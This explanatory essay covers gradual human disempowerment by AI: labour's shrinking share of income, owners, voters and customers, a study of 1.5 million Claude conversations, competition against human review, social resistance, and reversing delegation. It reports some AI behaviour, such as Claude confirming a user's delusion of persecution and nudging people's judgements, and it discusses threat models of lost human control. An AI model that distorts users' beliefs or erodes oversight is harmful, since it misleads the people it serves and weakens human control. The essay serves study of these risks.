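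Norway also relies partly on oil money, and its wealth fund pays for more than a fifth of the national budget. It has remained democratic, perhaps because it was a democracy long before it found oil. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its companies, ministries and army. No state has yet been able to do without people in all three, so we don't know what would happen if one could.

### Whether AI will remove the need

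The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is necessary for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but their wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

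Labour's share of income can fall even if nobody takes a pay cut. Suppose wages make up 60 of a total income of 100, and stay at 60 while the total grows by 10% a year. After 25 years, total income is about 1,083 and labour's share is 5.5%. Workers can buy as much as before, but they matter much less to companies as customers.

Restrepo assumes that AI can do everything, so the model cannot be used to predict whether it will. Some jobs might survive because people want a person in them. A reader of *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, which Kulveit published in February 2026, suggested posing for artists and holding posts with great authority over others. Only the second kind would preserve much human control, because human judges and ministers can still refuse.

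Institutions still need people for most of their important decisions. Most deployed AI agents return control to a person within ten steps, and staff still choose the Norwegian fund's investments. This could equally mean that delegation to AI is starting slowly or that it has a lasting limit.

### Owners, voters and customers

People who stop working do not lose every means of influence. They may own shares, and they can still vote and buy things.

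| Role | Influence without a job | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Receives profits and can replace directors | Many people own almost nothing, or let a manager vote their shares |
| Voter | Can remove a government | AI influences opinions, or does the work of officials who might refuse unlawful orders |
| Customer | Can refuse to buy | The money comes from the state, or an AI does the choosing |

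Cowen expects that many people will own AI and that these owners will keep one another in check. Mowshowitz answers that owners will have to let their AI systems act alone to keep up with rivals. But an owner who delegates can still collect the profits and, in principle, switch the system off. Mowshowitz's reply therefore works only if competition keeps owners from switching their systems off.

Legal ownership could give someone a reason to intervene. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", company-like entities that people would own and through which AI agents could hold assets. In response to the worry about disempowerment, the paper argues that the returns from automation will go somewhere anyway, and that a human owner would not be inclined to let an AI spend those assets on its own goals.

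Ownership is a poor substitute for political influence because owners depend on the state to protect their property. In his 2026 post, Kulveit complains that economists usually take property rights for granted, when owning something often means having an entry in a database run by a government or company. A state that no longer needed the owners might change the entry. Courts protect retired people's savings today under elected governments that answer to those people and to their working children.

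*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that AI that replaces labour would also make those who already hold power more effective and harder to displace. "Capital" here includes factories and data centres as well as money. A pensioner with a few shares has a claim on the profits from these facilities but little say over who may use them.

People can vote without having a job, but their votes express their own wishes only if they form their own opinions. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. Her parents can change what she wants by force or trickery, but often they just explain the consequences or show her something new. He suggests that adults might need legal protection from some kinds of influence, as children do. The experiment with X's feed shows that even a narrow ranking program can shift political opinions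 by several percentage points, though this is far less than controlling what voters want.

Customers have the least secure position of the three. Somebody living on a state payment can boycott a shop but cannot boycott the state.

### What data on deference and adoption measure

People also have less influence through ownership, votes and purchases if they let AI make the choices. *Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of how often that might happen. Sharma and three colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four were from Anthropic. The sample excluded use by business customers.

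The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone "situationally disempowered". The person might come to believe something false, make a value judgement that is not really their own, or act against their own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a driver who relies on satellite navigation is not disempowered. Neither is someone who chooses to follow good advice.

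Claude models sorted the conversations into four levels, from none to severe. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion of persecution. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software. Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 0.048% of conversations showed people acting on distorted beliefs, and 0.018% showed them regretting something they had done on Claude's advice, such as sending a message it had drafted. These figures are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

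Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether people, models or the kind of user who leaves feedback had changed. The ratings of potential are approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match.

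None of this measures control over institutions, and neither do adoption figures. A person could follow Claude's advice on every text message and still help vote out a government. It could also happen that a clear-headed citizen finds no official with the power to change a decision.

| Data | What they measure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of companies using AI | Whether somebody there uses it | Which decisions it makes, and whether anyone approves them |
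| Steps an agent takes before a person intervenes | How long it works alone | Whether the person understands the work or can undo it |
| Claude conversations | Risks to one person's beliefs, judgements and actions | Who controls that person's employer or government |

Individual deference could still add up to an institutional problem. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, somebody asks an AI to write to the authorities about a development that would clear a forest, and the letter does not express that person's real view. One such letter hardly matters, but if 10,000 residents used the same assistant and it leaned slightly towards development, the council might mistake the assistant's bias for the town's opinion. The council could check for this by interviewing a random sample of residents in person and comparing their views with the letters.

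### A high-speed trader and a long-term investor

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they cannot compete at all. How far they fall behind depends on how much they lose by waiting for a person, which varies enormously.

Suppose a high-speed trader spots a price difference that loses half its value every second. If a person takes ten seconds to approve the trade, only about 0.1% of the profit is left (1/2¹⁰), so no trader could require that approval and stay in business.

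Suppose a long-term investor expects to earn €5 million from a purchase over five years. If the profit arrives evenly, waiting a week for a review costs about €19,000. If the review has a 2% chance of preventing a €2 million mistake, it is worth €40,000 on average. The investor gains about €21,000, minus the reviewers' pay, so competition gives this investor a reason to keep the reviewers.

Even the trader does not have to hand over every decision. A loss limit set in advance does not delay trades, and a working one would have spared Knight Capital most of its losses. An exchange can also pause trading for everyone at once, so no firm falls behind by waiting.

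Cost is a greater threat to the investor's reviewers than speed, because clients may move to a rival that saves money by dismissing its own reviewers. Suppose firms that consult people less start with 10% of a market, and the other firms grow by 3% a year. The first group would need about 114 years to reach half the market if it grew by 5% a year, but about 14 years if it grew by 20%.

Asset managers do not yet report an advantage of that size. Few managers in Mercer's survey mentioned better returns, and Norway's fund cut its trading costs while people still made its investment decisions. Competition clearly rewards using AI, but these examples do not show that it rewards removing people from the most important decisions.

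### Whether people would push back

Another premise is that the economy, culture and the state weaken one another's safeguards. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics play a "shell game". In one reader's restatement, each expert assumes that a part of society outside their own field will solve the problem.

Small declines in several safeguards can add up to a large one. Suppose regulators, journalists and courts each independently catch half of all serious abuses, so that 12.5% escape all three. If AI makes each safeguard a little worse, so that it catches only 40%, the share that escapes rises to 21.6%, an increase of almost three quarters.

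But people might notice the extra abuses and demand stronger safeguards. Jedlička argues that the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of response. He calls them "largely technologically deterministic", meaning that technology drives events in them and society mostly reacts. He makes several specific objections:

- **Feedback:** In both scenarios, feedback only makes the risks worse. Nothing holds them back.
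- **Interpretation:** People act on what they believe about AI, just as depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail.
- **Conflict:** The scenarios give little attention to people organising for or against AI, and so treat them as onlookers.
- **Institutions:** The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and histories, so AI will not spread in the same way everywhere. Early choices may also lock countries into different paths.
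- **Psychology:** Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Others will resist AI because they feel it threatens their freedom.

Jedlička therefore expects branching paths, with possible reversals and sudden breaks. People might react so strongly to the AI they expect that they redirect its development before it exists, a possibility he calls a social singularity. In that case, predicting disempowerment might prevent it.

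His historical evidence includes the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect. American screenwriters had more success in 2023, when they went on strike and won contract rules on AI. But they had leverage because studios still needed writers, and gradual disempowerment would remove that need.

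Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, so the charge that they describe feedback running only one way is a little unfair. They propose taxes on AI revenue and required human oversight of key decisions. They doubt that such measures would hold, because companies that profit from automation could lobby against them, and automated police could stop protests before they had any effect. These reasons apply better to late resistance than to early resistance, because governments today still need human police officers and companies still need staff.

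Jedlička's critique has gaps as well, since he does not estimate how strong resistance would have to be or show how to use his mechanisms to predict which path a country will take. He accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before anyone revolted. His objections give good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth or the same everywhere, but less reason to think people would win.

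### Whether delegation can be reversed

Depending on AI is different from permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and never again having a realistic way to restore it. The second condition is much harder to meet.

To reverse a delegation, a single organisation needs enough staff with the skills to do the work, records of what the system was doing and why, and another supplier or a manual method that can take over. Some organisations have already tried to reverse a delegation.

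| Organisation | What happened | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's | In 2024 it ended a test of AI order-taking at more than 100 American drive-throughs | Staff were still in the restaurants |
| Klarna, a Swedish payments company | It said in 2024 that an AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again because quality had suffered | It could find people who knew the work, and it kept the assistant for most chats |
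| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | In 2025 it announced 45 call-centre job cuts after introducing a voice bot, then reversed them within weeks | A union challenged the cuts, and the bank could offer the same people their jobs back |
| Post Office | It was still using Horizon in 2025, six years after losing in the High Court | The replacement was late and over budget |

These are well-known cases, so they do not show how often companies succeed when they try to stop using an automated system. Answering calls and taking orders are also easier to hand back to people than running a fund. The Post Office had the most trouble leaving its system, Horizon, which is narrow automation, so this difficulty is older than general-purpose AI.

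The longer an organization leaves work to an AI, the harder it is to give that work back to people. Suppose an employer with 20 recruiters gives their work to an AI and stops replacing those who leave. It would need eight recruiters to choose staff without the AI. If 15% leave each year, about nine remain after five years, which is still enough. After ten years about four remain, and the employer would have to hire more recruiters before it could stop using the AI.

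Whether an employer can hire people when its AI fails depends on what other employers have done. Klarna could recruit because other companies had kept training and employing customer service staff. If every employer stopped at about the same time, each could tell its board that it would hire people if the AI failed, and all of them would be wrong. The same can happen with suppliers if 50 pension schemes all name the same small firm as their backup.

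Separate delegations most clearly add up to a loss of human control when organisations plan to replace their AI using the same workers or suppliers, because each plan depends on the others not being needed at the same time. A company that tested only its own plan would not discover this. A regulator could, by asking all the companies whom they expect to hire or which supplier they would switch to, and checking whether there would be enough workers and supplier capacity for all of them.

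Even then, the loss need not be permanent. A country that had stopped training agronomists could start again with its textbooks, soil records and retired experts, and might have enough agronomists within a decade. Someone would still need the authority to order the training and the money to pay for it.
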